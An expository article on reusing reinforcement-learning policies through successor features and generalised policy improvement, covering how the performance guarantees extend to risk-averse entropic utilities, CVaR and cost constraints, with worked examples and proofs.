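# Risk-sensitive and cost-constrained transfer with successor features

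## Reusing learned policies on new tasks, and three ways to measure risk

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. When the reward changes, the agent usually has to start again. Transfer methods let it reuse what it learned before. One of the simplest uses successor features, which forecast the measurable effects of each policy the agent has learned. The agent stores these forecasts and uses them to calculate how well each policy would do under a different reward, without running it again. The original method comes with a guarantee about average performance. Risk-sensitive and cost-constrained transfer is the attempt to keep such a guarantee for agents that must also avoid rare disasters or stay within a safety limit.

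In *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020) compared learning each task from scratch to a cook relearning how to chop, peel and stir for every new recipe. In *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021) also gave a safety reason for reusing learned policies, which is that many algorithms need millions of interactions with the environment, some of them costly or dangerous.

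### States, returns and action values

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ and gives the agent a reward r. The probability of moving to s′, written p(s′|s, a), depends only on s and a. These probabilities are the environment's dynamics. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

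The return is the sum of the rewards from some point on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

At γ = 0.95, a reward delayed by fourteen steps is worth about half as much. The return G is random because the dynamics are random, so the same policy started in the same state earns different returns on different runs. Standard reinforcement learning uses the mean return. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a once in state s and follows π from then on.

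Because Q^π gives the value of taking an action once and then following π, the agent can use it to check whether a single departure from π would increase its expected return. Bellman's policy improvement theorem builds on this by showing that a policy that always takes the action with the highest Q^π is at least as good as π in every state.

### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, considered tasks that share their states, actions and dynamics and differ only in the reward. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum,

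r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′)·w,

where φ is a vector of features, meaning quantities that the agent can measure on each transition, and w is a vector of weights that defines the task. One of their illustrations is a manufacturer whose production line stays much the same while prices move. Here φ counts the goods, w is the price list, and a new price list is a new task.

Put this reward into the definition of the action value, and w comes out of the expectation, because it is the same at every step:

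Q^π(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ^π(s, a)·w.

The vector ψ^π(s, a) contains the policy's successor features, each of which is the expected discounted total of one feature. Because the dynamics affect only ψ and the task affects only w, an agent that learned ψ under last year's prices can value the same policy under this year's prices with one dot product. Later papers, including that of Gimelfarb and colleagues, call this step generalised policy evaluation (GPE).

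Learning ψ takes no new machinery. It obeys the recursion

ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γψ^π(s′, π(s′))],

which is the ordinary Bellman equation for values with the features standing where the reward normally stands. Any algorithm that learns values can therefore learn ψ. If nobody hands the agent the weights of the new task, it can estimate them by regression from the rewards it observes, which is a much easier problem than learning a policy.

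The linear form of the reward is a real restriction for a family of tasks, because the designer must choose φ before the tasks arrive. It doesn't restrict a single task, since the reward itself can serve as a feature. A follow-up paper, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019), showed that some guarantee remains even for rewards that no choice of w reproduces exactly. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, bound the loss from a poor fit by 2/(1−γ) times the largest gap between the true reward and φ·w.

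In a small environment, the designer can give every state-action pair its own feature, equal to 1 when the agent takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise. Then ψ lists the expected discounted number of visits to each pair from the chosen starting point, which is the policy's occupancy measure. The expected return is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for its pair. Some papers, including *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), multiply the occupancy measure by 1−γ so that its entries sum to one, which changes only the scale. With coarser features, ψ summarizes the occupancy measure.

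### Combining policies

An agent with several source policies, learned earlier and stored, could evaluate each of them on the target task and run the winner. Generalised policy improvement (GPI) is more ambitious. In each state, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of the stored policies:

π(s) = argmax over a of max over i of Q_i(s, a),

where Q_i is the action value of source policy π_i on the target task.

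A toy case shows why this can beat simply picking the winner. A robot makes two moves and then stops. It gathers ore and wood, so φ = (ore, wood), and γ is 0.5 to keep the arithmetic easy. At the first stop, going left yields 2 ore and going right yields 1 wood. At the second stop, left yields 1 ore and right yields 2 wood. Source policy π₁ always goes left, which is optimal when only ore pays, w = (1, 0). Source policy π₂ always goes right, which is optimal when only wood pays, w = (0, 1). The target task pays 1 for each, so w = (1, 1). At the first stop the robot has four options to compare:

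| First move, then policy | ψ | Value ψ·w |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then π₁ | (2.5, 0) | 2.5 |
| Right, then π₁ | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 |
| Left, then π₂ | (2, 1) | 3 |
| Right, then π₂ | (0, 2) | 2 |

On its own, π₁ earns 2.5 and π₂ earns 2. GPI picks the highest entry in the table, 3, so the robot goes left. The second stop is the last, so left has value 1 and right has value 2, and the robot goes right. It earns 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, which is more than either source policy earns and the maximum possible here. Neither source policy takes this route, and the robot found it without training on the target task.

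Barreto and colleagues proved the general version as their first theorem. Let ε be the value error, so that every estimated action value lies within ε of the true one, for all states, actions and source policies. Then the GPI policy satisfies

Q^π(s, a) ≥ max over i of Q_i(s, a) − 2ε/(1−γ)

for every s and a. With exact values, GPI does at least as well as the best source policy from every state, and the best source policy can be a different one in different states.

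The steps of the proof matter once risk enters. For the case of exact values, let M(s, a) be the highest Q_i(s, a) over the source policies. Suppose the agent takes action a in s, lands in s′, chooses an action a′ there by GPI, and then receives M(s′, a′) as a lump sum. GPI chooses the action with the largest M at s′, so the lump sum is at least Q_i(s′, π_i(s′)) for every i. The reward now plus the discounted lump sum therefore has an expected value of at least Q_i(s, a) for every i, and hence of at least M(s, a). By the same argument, delaying the lump sum by one more step of GPI does not lower the value at s′, and a higher value at s′ can only raise the expectation at s. As this delay is repeated, discounting shrinks the lump sum to zero and the total value converges to Q^π, which is therefore at least M.

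With estimated values, each step can lose up to (1+γ)ε. The discounted sum of these losses is at most (1+γ)ε/(1−γ), and converting the estimates back to true values adds at most another ε, so the total loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ).

This penalty is large, at 40 times ε when γ = 0.95 and 200 times ε when γ = 0.99. Because ε is the largest error over all state-action pairs, one bad estimate can make the bound loose for all of them. In the toy case, an error of 0.6 can make the robot choose wrongly twice. At the first stop, it may estimate 2.6 for right and 2.4 for left, so it goes right. At the second, it may estimate 1.6 for left and 1.4 for right, so it goes left and earns 1.5. That is 1 less than π₁ earns, and the theorem allows a shortfall of up to 2.4.

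The second theorem compares GPI with the optimum on the target task. Suppose that each source policy is optimal for its own task, with weights w_j, and write φ_max for the largest length of any feature vector. Then

Q^opt(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ (2/(1−γ)) × (φ_max × min over j of ‖w − w_j‖ + ε).

An agent should do well on a task that resembles one it has already solved. The argument uses the source task nearest to the target. If the rewards of the two tasks differ by at most δ, the source task's optimal policy loses at most 2δ/(1−γ) on the target, and δ is at most φ_max times the distance between the tasks' weights. The rest of the bound follows from the first theorem. Barreto and colleagues pointed out that a designer could spread source tasks over the relevant region of weights to obtain a bound for every task in it.

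This bound can be loose. In the toy case the distance is 1, φ_max is 2 and ε is 0, so the bound permits a loss of 8, although no policy can earn more than 3. GPI was exactly optimal there, but the theorem could not have guaranteed even a mediocre result. The bound is mainly useful for showing how the loss scales with the distance between tasks.

The experiments in the same paper were more encouraging than the constants. In one, an agent crossed four rooms and collected or avoided objects of three classes, whose rewards changed at random over a sequence of 250 tasks. Its average return was more than double that of another method that reused old policies, which in turn had roughly doubled the return of Q-learning, a standard algorithm with no transfer. In another experiment, a simulated two-joint arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also improved at the other 8. Both experiments measured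 mean return, which a rare terrible run would lower only slightly.

### Three measures of risk

Gimelfarb and colleagues said they looked beyond the mean because expected return can under-represent low-probability catastrophes. For example, two robots each cross a warehouse many times, and part of the floor is hazardous. The cost of a run is the undiscounted number of steps the robot spends on that part. The steady robot spends 1 step there on every run. The erratic robot avoids it in nine runs out of ten and spends 10 steps there in the remaining one.

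| | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of cost | 0 | 9 |
| Mean cost of the worst tenth of runs | 1 | 10 |

Variance is the expected squared distance from the mean. For the erratic robot it is 0.9 × (0 − 1)² + 0.1 × (10 − 1)² = 9. Gimelfarb and colleagues measure risk this way. They maximise an entropic utility, which is approximately the mean return minus a penalty on variance. The weakness of variance is that it treats good and bad deviations alike, so a robot that occasionally finishes far ahead of schedule has the same variance as one that occasionally finishes equally far behind.

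The last row of the table is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α = 0.1. CVaR is the mean return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For costs, the worst outcomes are the highest ones. Papers differ in which tail they measure and whether they label it α or 1−α, and *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains both conventions and how to convert between them. Under the convention here, a smaller α means more caution. CVaR equals the ordinary mean at α = 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as α falls to 0, as *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) notes for costs.

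For the erratic robot, the CVaR of cost is 10 at any α up to 0.1. At α = 0.2 it is 5, because half of the worst fifth of its runs cost 10 and half cost nothing. *Burning RED* (2024) defines CVaR as an average of quantiles, which gives these values. A simpler formula averages all outcomes at least as bad as the one at the cut-off, but it gives 1 at α = 0.2. The cut-off there falls among the runs that cost nothing, so the formula averages over every run. The paper restricts this formula to distributions that have no jump at the cut-off.

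CVaR has an advantage over variance because good surprises outside the tail don't affect it. But someone has to choose α, and a disaster may barely register at the chosen level. Suppose a third robot spends 100 steps in the hazard once in a thousand runs and none otherwise. Over the worst tenth of its runs, it averages 1 step in the hazard, the same as the steady robot.

The third approach limits cost with a constraint instead of including it in the objective. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a framework that *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) traces to Altman's work of 1999, has a reward and a separate cost. In *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent maximises expected return while keeping expected cumulative cost at or below κ. The same constraint can be written as V_c ≥ τ, where the expected safety score V_c is minus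 the expected cumulative cost and τ = −κ. A constraint spares the designer from deciding in advance how many delivered parcels justify one step in the hazard. The designer sets a limit, and the usual algorithms find the exchange rate as a Lagrange multiplier.

However, an expected-cost limit does not distinguish the two robots, because both comply if κ is 1 or more and both fail if it is lower. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of a process with a maximum temperature. The guarantee is only statistical, so single violations are allowed as long as the expected cost over many episodes stays under the limit.

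The reason is that the occupancy measure is an expectation, and both robots have the same expected time in the hazard. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* shows that expected return and expected cost are both linear in this measure, which turns a small CMDP into a linear program that standard software can solve. Successor features have the same limitation. If φ includes "steps in the hazard" as a feature, the corresponding entry of ψ is 1 for both robots. Averaging lets ψ be reused with little computation, but it also removes the difference between the robots that variance and CVaR measure.

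### Chance and ignorance

All of these quantities describe aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the environment. An agent may also have epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not having learned enough. In the Tetris example of *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), the random shape of each new piece is aleatoric, while a designer who does not know in advance which arcade game the agent will face has epistemic uncertainty about that game's dynamics. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) gives the example of a coin, where more flips sharpen the estimate of its bias but leave the next flip just as random.

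The distinction matters for safety because the two kinds of risk have different remedies. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats stationary obstacles as a typical epistemic danger, since an agent can avoid them once it has learned where they are. The erratic robot's bad runs might similarly come from a map error that matters on one delivery in ten, which more data would correct. But if they happen because the floor turns slippery at random on one run in ten, more data will not help, and a cautious agent should take another route.

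The table also assumes that the one-in-ten probability is known. Suppose an engineer has to estimate it from ten test runs. The chance that the erratic robot avoids the hazard in all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, and its estimated mean cost, variance and CVaR would then all be zero. The engineer would rank it as safer than the steady robot on mean cost and CVaR, and level with it on variance. In the GPI theorems, ε accounts for this kind of error, and a more cautious objective does not make ε smaller. If anything, it makes estimation harder, and Gimelfarb and colleagues say that their risk-averse utility is harder to estimate than the plain mean.

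Suppose the erratic robot improves slightly, so that it spends 10 steps in the hazard in 9 per cent of runs. Its expected cost is then 0.9. If the reward is minus the cost and the agent has stored both robots' policies, GPI chooses the erratic route at the starting point. The first theorem still holds, because the expected return is no worse than under either source policy. But the mean cost of the worst tenth of runs is 9, compared with 1 on the steady route.

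Making the objective risk-sensitive by replacing the expectation with a risk measure can invalidate the proof of the first theorem. The proof uses two properties of the expectation: the value of a run splits into a reward now and a value later, and a better future never makes the present worse. The mean minus a variance penalty can violate the second property, and the CVaR of a whole return does not in general satisfy the first. GPE also relies on the expectation, because it factors w out of it. Since 2021, researchers have studied whether the GPI guarantee still holds when the objective includes risk, and what assumptions it requires.

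## 2021: policy improvement when the goal is a risk-averse utility

Gimelfarb and colleagues proved that GPI's guarantee holds for one risk-averse objective, the entropic utility. The proof assumes that the agent uses this utility to evaluate its stored policies on the new task. Training the stored policies to be risk-averse isn't enough. In the paper's opening example, two such policies combine into a hazardous one.

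### The trap grid

The example is a five-by-five grid. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and reaching the goal cell gives a reward of 20. With probability 0.8 the agent takes its chosen action, and otherwise it takes a uniformly random one. Some cells hold traps, of type X or type Y. Entering a trap ends the episode with a fixed penalty, so the agent misses the goal reward even if that penalty is zero.

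The tasks differ only in the penalties for the two types of trap, X and Y. Both penalties are 20 in one source task and 0 in the other. In the target task, the penalty is 20 for X and 0 for Y. Gimelfarb and colleagues solved both source tasks for a risk-averse agent (β = −0.1). The agent takes a safe route when both penalties are 20 and a hazardous one when both are 0. The best route for the target task lies between these, because only the X traps are worth a detour.

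They then used GPI to combine the two source policies in two ways and simulated 5,000 test runs. When the agent evaluated the source policies with the risk-averse utility, the combined policy followed the best route for the target, using parts of both source policies. When it evaluated them by expected return, the combined policy was hazardous.

This happens because GPI compares only numbers, regardless of how the source policies were produced. If the numbers are expected returns, it picks the action with the highest expected return, and in this grid a risk-neutral agent prefers the hazardous path in all three tasks. A single grid built for the purpose can't show how common this is elsewhere, but it does show that cautious policies are not automatically safe to combine.

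### The entropic utility

For a random return R, the entropic utility is

U_β[R] = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)].

With β negative, exp(βR) is small for good returns and grows exponentially as returns get worse. The average inside the logarithm therefore gives bad runs extra weight, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of reward. If R is certain, its utility is simply R. As β approaches 0, the utility approaches the plain mean, and for β near 0 it expands into

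U_β[R] = E[R] + (β/2) Var[R] + terms of order β².

Gimelfarb and colleagues use this expansion to interpret β as a price on variance. It is a good guide only while β times the spread of the returns is small. The warehouse robots show what happens otherwise. Here the return is minus the number of steps in the hazard, β is −0.1, and the lucky robot is a new one with the same mean and variance as the erratic one:

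| Robot | Return | Mean | Mean + (β/2) variance | Entropic utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | −1 always | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Erratic | −10 in one run in ten, otherwise 0 | −1 | −1.45 | −1.59 |
| Lucky | 8 in one run in ten, otherwise −2 | −1 | −1.45 | −1.35 |
| Rare disaster | −100 in one run in a thousand, otherwise 0 | −0.1 | −0.60 | −31.4 |

The utility distinguishes the erratic robot from the lucky one, which variance can't do. The robot with the rare disaster, in the last row, is the best of the four by mean and variance but by far the worst by the exact utility. Its one bad run has a weight of exp(10), about 22,000, which far more than offsets its probability of one in a thousand.

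Gimelfarb and colleagues write in their conclusion that the entropic utility does not capture tail risk. This criticism seems too harsh for the exact utility, though it is fair for the mean-variance approximation they use in practice.

The utility can also change the agent's choice in the case where GPI chose the erratic route because its expected cost had fallen to 0.9. At β = −0.1, that route has a utility of −1.44, against −1 for the steady one, so the agent stays on the steady route. If β is between about −0.023 and 0, the agent still chooses the erratic route.

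The effect of β depends on the size of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on choices as doubling β, because U_β[2R] = 2U_{2β}[R]. Doubling a target task's weights therefore doubles the effective risk aversion at the same β. A designer who has tuned β on the source tasks should probably tune it again if the target's rewards are on a different scale.

### Why the value of a run still splits into now and later

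The entropic utility has a recursion like the one behind the original GPI proof, because the exponential turns a sum into a product. Consider an episode that ends after step T, with no discounting, and write G′ for the rewards that follow the current one. Then

E[exp(β(r + G′))] = E[exp(βr) × E[exp(βG′) | s′]].

The inner expectation is exp(β × the utility of continuing from s′). Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

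Q^π_h(s, a) = U_β[r(s, a, s′) + Q^π_{h+1}(s′, π(s′))],

where Q^π_h(s, a) is now the utility, at step h, of taking action a and then following π. This is the ordinary Bellman equation with U_β in place of the expectation. The policies may depend on the step h as well as the state, though the formulas here leave that out of π(s′).

Many risk measures have no such recursion, and an agent that uses one of them can contradict its earlier choices. Slides by Gimelfarb and colleagues illustrate this with a two-stage gamble, adapted here to coin tosses. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.6, nobody knows which, and a firm must pay 100 if two tosses differ. The firm measures risk by the higher of the expected costs under the two probabilities. Before the first toss, both are 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 100 = 48, so the firm prefers the gamble to a certain cost of 50. After the first toss, the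 higher expected cost is 60 whichever way the coin landed, so the firm would rather pay 50. It could have predicted this reversal before the first toss.

The entropic utility rules this out. Today's utility depends on the future only through the utilities of tomorrow's states, so a plan that is better in every one of those states is better today. According to Gimelfarb and colleagues, citing Kupper and Schachermayer, no other utility function combines this consistency with the recursion and the properties that their proofs need. The plain mean is the special case β = 0. The agent also does not need to remember how much it has earned. Past rewards add the same constant to the utility of every option, so some policy that depends only on the current state and step is optimal.

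### The guarantee for combined policies

Lemma 1 of the paper lists four properties of the utility. The proofs lean on them unequally:

| Property | Meaning | Role in the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If X is at least Y in every outcome, U[X] ≥ U[Y] | Carries Theorem 1 |
| Cash invariance | U[X + c] = U[X] + c for any fixed c | Carries Theorem 1 |
| Concavity, for β < 0 | A blend of two returns has at least the blended utility | Enters only through non-expansion |
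| Non-expansion | Changing the return by at most d in every outcome changes U by at most d | Carries Theorem 2 |

The mean-variance formula lacks monotonicity. A free lottery ticket that pays 30 with probability 0.1 has a mean of 3 and a variance of 81. At β = −0.1, the formula gives 3 − 4.05 = −1.05, which is worse than having no ticket. The ticket's exact utility is about +1.

Theorem 1 starts from any set of deterministic source policies. It doesn't require them to be risk-averse, or optimal for anything. The agent applies GPI to estimates of each policy's utility on the target task, and the value error ε is now the largest error in those utilities at any step. The combined policy π then satisfies

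Q^π_h(s, a) ≥ max over i of Q_{i,h}(s, a) − 2(T−h+1)ε,

where Q_{i,h} is the true utility of source policy i, and T−h+1 is the number of steps left, counting the current one.

The proof is by backward induction from the end of the episode. After the last step, no reward remains, so the claim holds trivially. Suppose the claim holds from step h+1 onwards, and let M(s′, a′) be the highest true utility of action a′ under any source policy at step h+1.

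1. The recursion gives the combined policy's utility at step h as U_β[r + Q^π_{h+1}(s′, π(s′))]. By assumption, the quantity in brackets is at least r + M(s′, π(s′)) − 2(T−h)ε for every possible s′. Monotonicity extends the inequality from the brackets to the utility.
2. The agent chose π(s′) from estimates. The chosen action may look up to ε better than it is, and a better action up to ε worse, so M(s′, π(s′)) is at most 2ε below the best M available at s′. The best M is in turn at least the utility of following source policy i from s′. By monotonicity, the agent can put that lower figure in the brackets too.
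3. The accumulated loss of 2(T−h+1)ε is the same in every outcome, so cash invariance moves it outside the utility. What remains in the brackets is the reward plus the utility of following policy i, and by the recursion its utility is Q_{i,h}(s, a).

These steps don't use concavity, so the theorem also holds for a risk-seeking agent, which has positive β. GPI preserves the attitude to risk that the designer sets through β, whether or not that attitude is a good one.

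Gimelfarb and colleagues call their bounds tight and cite a result for the risk-neutral case. A simple example shows that the bounds are also tight in the risk-averse case. Suppose there are two actions that always lead to the same next state. The first earns 2ε and the second earns nothing, and the source policy always takes the first. Errors of ε can make the two actions look equally good at every step, so the combined policy may always take the second and earn 2ε less per step than the source policy. Nothing in the example is random, so the utility equals the return for any β.

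The strength of risk aversion does not appear in the loss term, but it can increase the error ε. Suppose an engineer estimates the utility of the robot with the rare disaster from 1,000 test runs. The chance that the disaster never occurs in them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and the estimated utility is then 0 instead of −31.4. The same runs would give an error of 0.1 in the expected return. The guarantee has the same constant in both cases, but it can be much weaker for the risk-averse utility because the error that the constant multiplies can be 300 times as large.

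### Distance from the best possible policy

Theorem 2 compares the combined policy with the optimum for the target. It does require each source policy to be optimal for its own task at the same β. Let δ_r be the largest difference between the rewards of the target and those of the nearest source task, over all transitions. Then

|Q^π_h(s, a) − Q^opt_h(s, a)| ≤ 2(T−h+1)(δ_r + ε).

Moving from the source task to the target changes the reward by at most δ_r at each step. By non-expansion, the best achievable utility then changes by at most (T−h+1)δ_r, and so does the utility of the source task's optimal policy. That policy's utility on the target is therefore within 2(T−h+1)δ_r of the optimum, and Theorem 1 completes the proof.

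Gimelfarb and colleagues derive non-expansion from concavity, using a duality formula that also allows the utility to be interpreted as a worst case over altered dynamics. A shorter proof uses only monotonicity and cash invariance. If f(X) is at most g(X) + d in every outcome, these properties imply that U[f(X)] is at most U[g(X)] + d, and the same holds with f and g exchanged. Both theorems therefore rely on the recursion and the first two properties in the table. Another risk measure can be tested against these conditions first. CVaR of the whole return, for example, does not satisfy the recursion.

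Like its risk-neutral predecessor, Theorem 2 is weak in practice. In the trap grid, each source task differs from the target by 20 on one type of trap, so δ_r is 20. Over the 35 steps of a test run, the theorem's bound on the loss is 2 × 35 × 20 = 1,400, although every run returns between −55 and 20. A trap ends the episode, so the difference can occur only once per run, and applying non-expansion to the whole return lowers the bound to 40. Even this bound is loose, since the combined policy was optimal and its loss was therefore zero.

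### From utility to the chance of a disaster

A designer will usually want to know how likely a disaster is. A utility of −5 doesn't give that probability directly, but it does imply a limit on it. The derivation and figures here follow from the definition of the utility, but Gimelfarb and colleagues don't give them.

Markov's inequality says that a non-negative random quantity reaches a level k with probability at most its mean divided by k. Apply it to exp(−|β|R), which is large when the return is bad. The return is at or below x exactly when exp(−|β|R) is at least exp(−|β|x), and by the definition of the utility the mean of exp(−|β|R) is exp(−|β|U). Hence

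P(R ≤ x) ≤ exp(−|β|(U − x)).

If β = −0.1, a policy has a utility of −5, and a disaster is a return of −40 or worse, the bound on the probability of a disaster is exp(−0.1 × 35), or about 3 per cent. If the designer knew only that the mean return is at least −5 and that no return can exceed 20, Markov's inequality would give a bound of 25/60, or about 42 per cent.

The bound can be close to the actual probability. For the robot with the rare disaster, it limits the chance of a return of −100 to 0.105 per cent, and the actual chance is 0.1 per cent. It is looser for the erratic robot, where the bound is 43 per cent and the actual chance is 10 per cent.

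Now suppose the best source policy has a utility of −5 and the agent combines its policies using estimates with ε = 0.5, over 21 steps. Theorem 1 allows a loss of 2 × 21 × 0.5 = 21, so it guarantees a utility of only −26. The bound on the chance of disaster rises to exp(−0.1 × 14), or about 25 per cent. Over 35 steps, the length of a run in the trap grid, the guaranteed utility is −40 and the bound is an uninformative 100 per cent.

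Because an additive loss in utility becomes multiplicative in probability, estimation error multiplies the bound by exp(2|β|nε) over n steps, which is about 8 in the 21-step case. With β = −0.2 and the same ε, the factor would be about 67. To keep the factor below 2 at β = −0.1, the designer would have to keep ε under about 0.17 for every state, action and step. That is demanding when returns are on a scale of tens, and it is hard to confirm for a learned model.

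Even with perfect estimates, the theorem does not rule out more frequent disasters. Suppose one source policy always returns −5, while another returns 10 in 98 per cent of runs and −40 in the rest. At β = −0.1, the second policy has a utility of −3.7, so an agent maximising utility at the start chooses it and accepts a 2 per cent chance of disaster that the first policy avoids. At β = −0.2, the second policy's utility falls to about −20, and the agent chooses the first. The designer sets this trade-off through β. The guarantee is also relative to the source policies, so if all of them are dangerous, the combined policy may be too.

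### Discounting and the state that tracks it

So far, rewards have been undiscounted. Discounting complicates the recursion because it makes the agent less risk-averse about later rewards than about immediate ones. Scaling a return by γ also scales β by γ, since U_β[γG] = γU_{γβ}[G]. With γ = 0.95, an agent that starts at β = −2 treats rewards 45 steps ahead as if β were about −0.2. The right action at that later step therefore depends on how much discounting has accumulated, which the ordinary state doesn't record.

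The remedy that Gimelfarb and colleagues take from Bäuerle and Rieder is to add a number z to the state. It starts at 1, the agent multiplies it by γ at each step, and every reward counts z times. The recursion becomes

J^π(s, a, z) = U_β[z r(s, a, s′) + J^π(s′, π(s′, γz), γz)],

and the utility from the start of the run is J^π at z = 1. Both theorems then carry over, provided that the error of the estimates is at most εz. The loss in Theorem 1 becomes 2εz/(1−γ), and the bound in Theorem 2 becomes 2(δ_r + ε)z/(1−γ). At z = 1 and ε measured in units of utility, the first of these matches the original risk-neutral theorem.

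Tracking z takes a lot of computation in practice, because the agent would have to learn its forecasts for z = 1, γ, γ² and so on, and update all of them after each transition. Gimelfarb and colleagues therefore use policies that ignore z, and their algorithms always score actions as if z were 1. In Appendix A.2 they argue that this does not affect Theorem 1, because the theorem covers arbitrary source policies.

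That argument is correct for the source policies but doesn't cover the combined policy. The discounted proof in Appendix B.3 replaces the action the agent takes at s′ with the one that has the highest estimate at the current z. An agent that always scores actions at z = 1 may take a different action.

The gap appears in a two-step example with γ = 0.5 and β = −0.1. Nothing happens at the first step. At the second, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 4 and a fair coin toss for 10 or 0. One source policy always takes the certain reward, and the other always takes the toss.

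| | Utility scored at z = 1 | Utility scored at z = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain reward | 4 | 2 |
| Coin toss | 3.80 | 2.19 |

By the second step z is 0.5, so the toss is the better choice for an agent maximising the utility of its discounted return from the start of the run. An agent that scores its options at z = 1 takes the certain reward instead. Its utility measured from the start is 2, below the 2.19 of the source policy that takes the toss. The combined policy is therefore worse than one of its sources, even though the example has no estimation error.

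This mistake makes the agent too cautious, because it applies its full risk aversion to rewards that discounting has already halved. The theorem still covers this case if we treat the score at z = 1 as a faulty estimate of the score at the current z and include the difference in ε. Elsewhere in Appendix A.2, Gimelfarb and colleagues say that the error from ignoring z can go into ε. In the example, this adds 0.58 to ε, which allows a loss of up to about 2.3, while the actual loss is 0.19. The policies that people actually run therefore still have a guarantee, but ε no longer shrinks to zero as the estimates improve. The extra error can be as large as the gap between a policy's mean and its utility, which is widest for strongly risk-averse agents and highly variable returns.

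One can also put γ directly into the recursion, as V(s, a) = U_β[r + γV(s′, π(s′))], and never track z. The proof of Theorem 1 then works for policies that depend only on the state, with a loss of 2ε/(1−γ). For negative β, concavity makes U_β[γX] at least γU_β[X], so V never exceeds the true utility of the discounted return, and the tail bound remains valid with V in place of U. For the coin toss, V is 1.90 at the start, which is below 2.19.

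Gimelfarb and colleagues note that their results could extend to repeated utilities of this general kind, but they consider GPE for these utilities an open problem. It is difficult because V applies the exponential again at every step, with the task's weights inside it. The utility of the whole return applies the exponential only once, to a weighted sum of feature totals, so an agent that has stored the joint distribution of those totals for a policy can calculate that policy's utility for any weights.

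## 2021: computing the risk of a stored policy on a new task

Storing the joint distribution of the feature totals would take far too much memory. With 13 features and 51 possible values each, a table would need about 10²² cells for every state and action. Gimelfarb and colleagues therefore keep only the means and covariances of the totals. The agent can use these to calculate an approximate entropic utility for a new task without further learning.

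### A score from means and covariances

Let Ψ be the vector of feature totals that a policy collects on one run, starting from state s and action a. It is random, and its mean is the successor features ψ. The return is Ψ·w, so the expansion of the entropic utility gives

U_β[Ψ·w] ≈ E[Ψ·w] + (β/2) Var[Ψ·w].

The mean of Ψ·w is ψ·w. The variance of a weighted sum is the sum of w_i w_j Cov(Ψ_i, Ψ_j) over all pairs of features i and j. If Σ is the matrix of these covariances, with the variances on its diagonal, the sum is wᵀΣw. The agent therefore scores an action by

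score(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w + (β/2) wᵀΣ(s, a)w.

Neither ψ nor Σ depends on w or β, so the agent can evaluate a stored policy for a new task and a new level of caution without new experience. Suppose the steady and erratic warehouse robots both deliver 5 parcels on every run, and the features are parcels and steps in the hazard. Both robots have ψ = (5, 1). The steady robot's Σ is all zeros, and the erratic robot's has a single non-zero entry, a variance of 9 for hazard steps. With w = (1, −1) and β = −0.1, they score 4 and 3.55. If the operator triples the penalty for a hazard step, the scores become 2 and −2.05, because the expected penalty triples but its variance grows ninefold. If the operator then relaxes β to −0.02, the erratic robot scores 1.19.

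The risk-aware theorems still apply when GPI uses this score instead of the exact utility. According to Gimelfarb and colleagues, ε then includes the errors in ψ and Σ and everything the expansion leaves out.

### Learning the covariance

The agent learns ψ as before. For Σ, Gimelfarb and colleagues extend to several features a method that Sherstan and colleagues had developed for the variance of a single return. It uses the Bellman residual, which is the change in the forecast total after one transition:

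δ = φ(s, a, s′) + ψ(s′, π(s′)) − ψ(s, a).

If ψ is exact, δ averages zero, and any single δ reflects only luck. The gap between a run's total and its forecast at s equals δ plus the gap that remains at s′. Multiplying this sum by itself produces cross terms between δ and the later gap. They vanish on average, because the later total averages out to its forecast wherever the transition led. What remains is

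Σ(s, a) = E[δδᵀ + Σ(s′, π(s′))],

where δδᵀ is the matrix of products of the residuals. This is again a Bellman equation, with δδᵀ as a pseudo-reward, so ordinary value-learning methods can solve it. With discounting, the second term is multiplied by γ², because variance scales with the square.

Suppose the erratic robot's first transition determines whether the run is bad. The forecast starts at 1 hazard step. It falls to 0 in nine runs out of ten and rises to 10 in the tenth, so δ is −1 or 9. The mean of δ² is 9, which is the whole variance because nothing random happens afterwards.

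Theorem 3 in the paper concerns an agent whose forecast ψ̃ is only approximate. Write η for the error level, since ε already means the value error. Suppose that the squared length of the error in ψ̃(s, a) is at most η, and that the average product of the estimated residual δ̃ with the forecast error at the next state is at most η in size. Then

‖Σ(s, a) − E[δ̃δ̃ᵀ + Σ̃(s′, π(s′))]‖ ≤ 3η.

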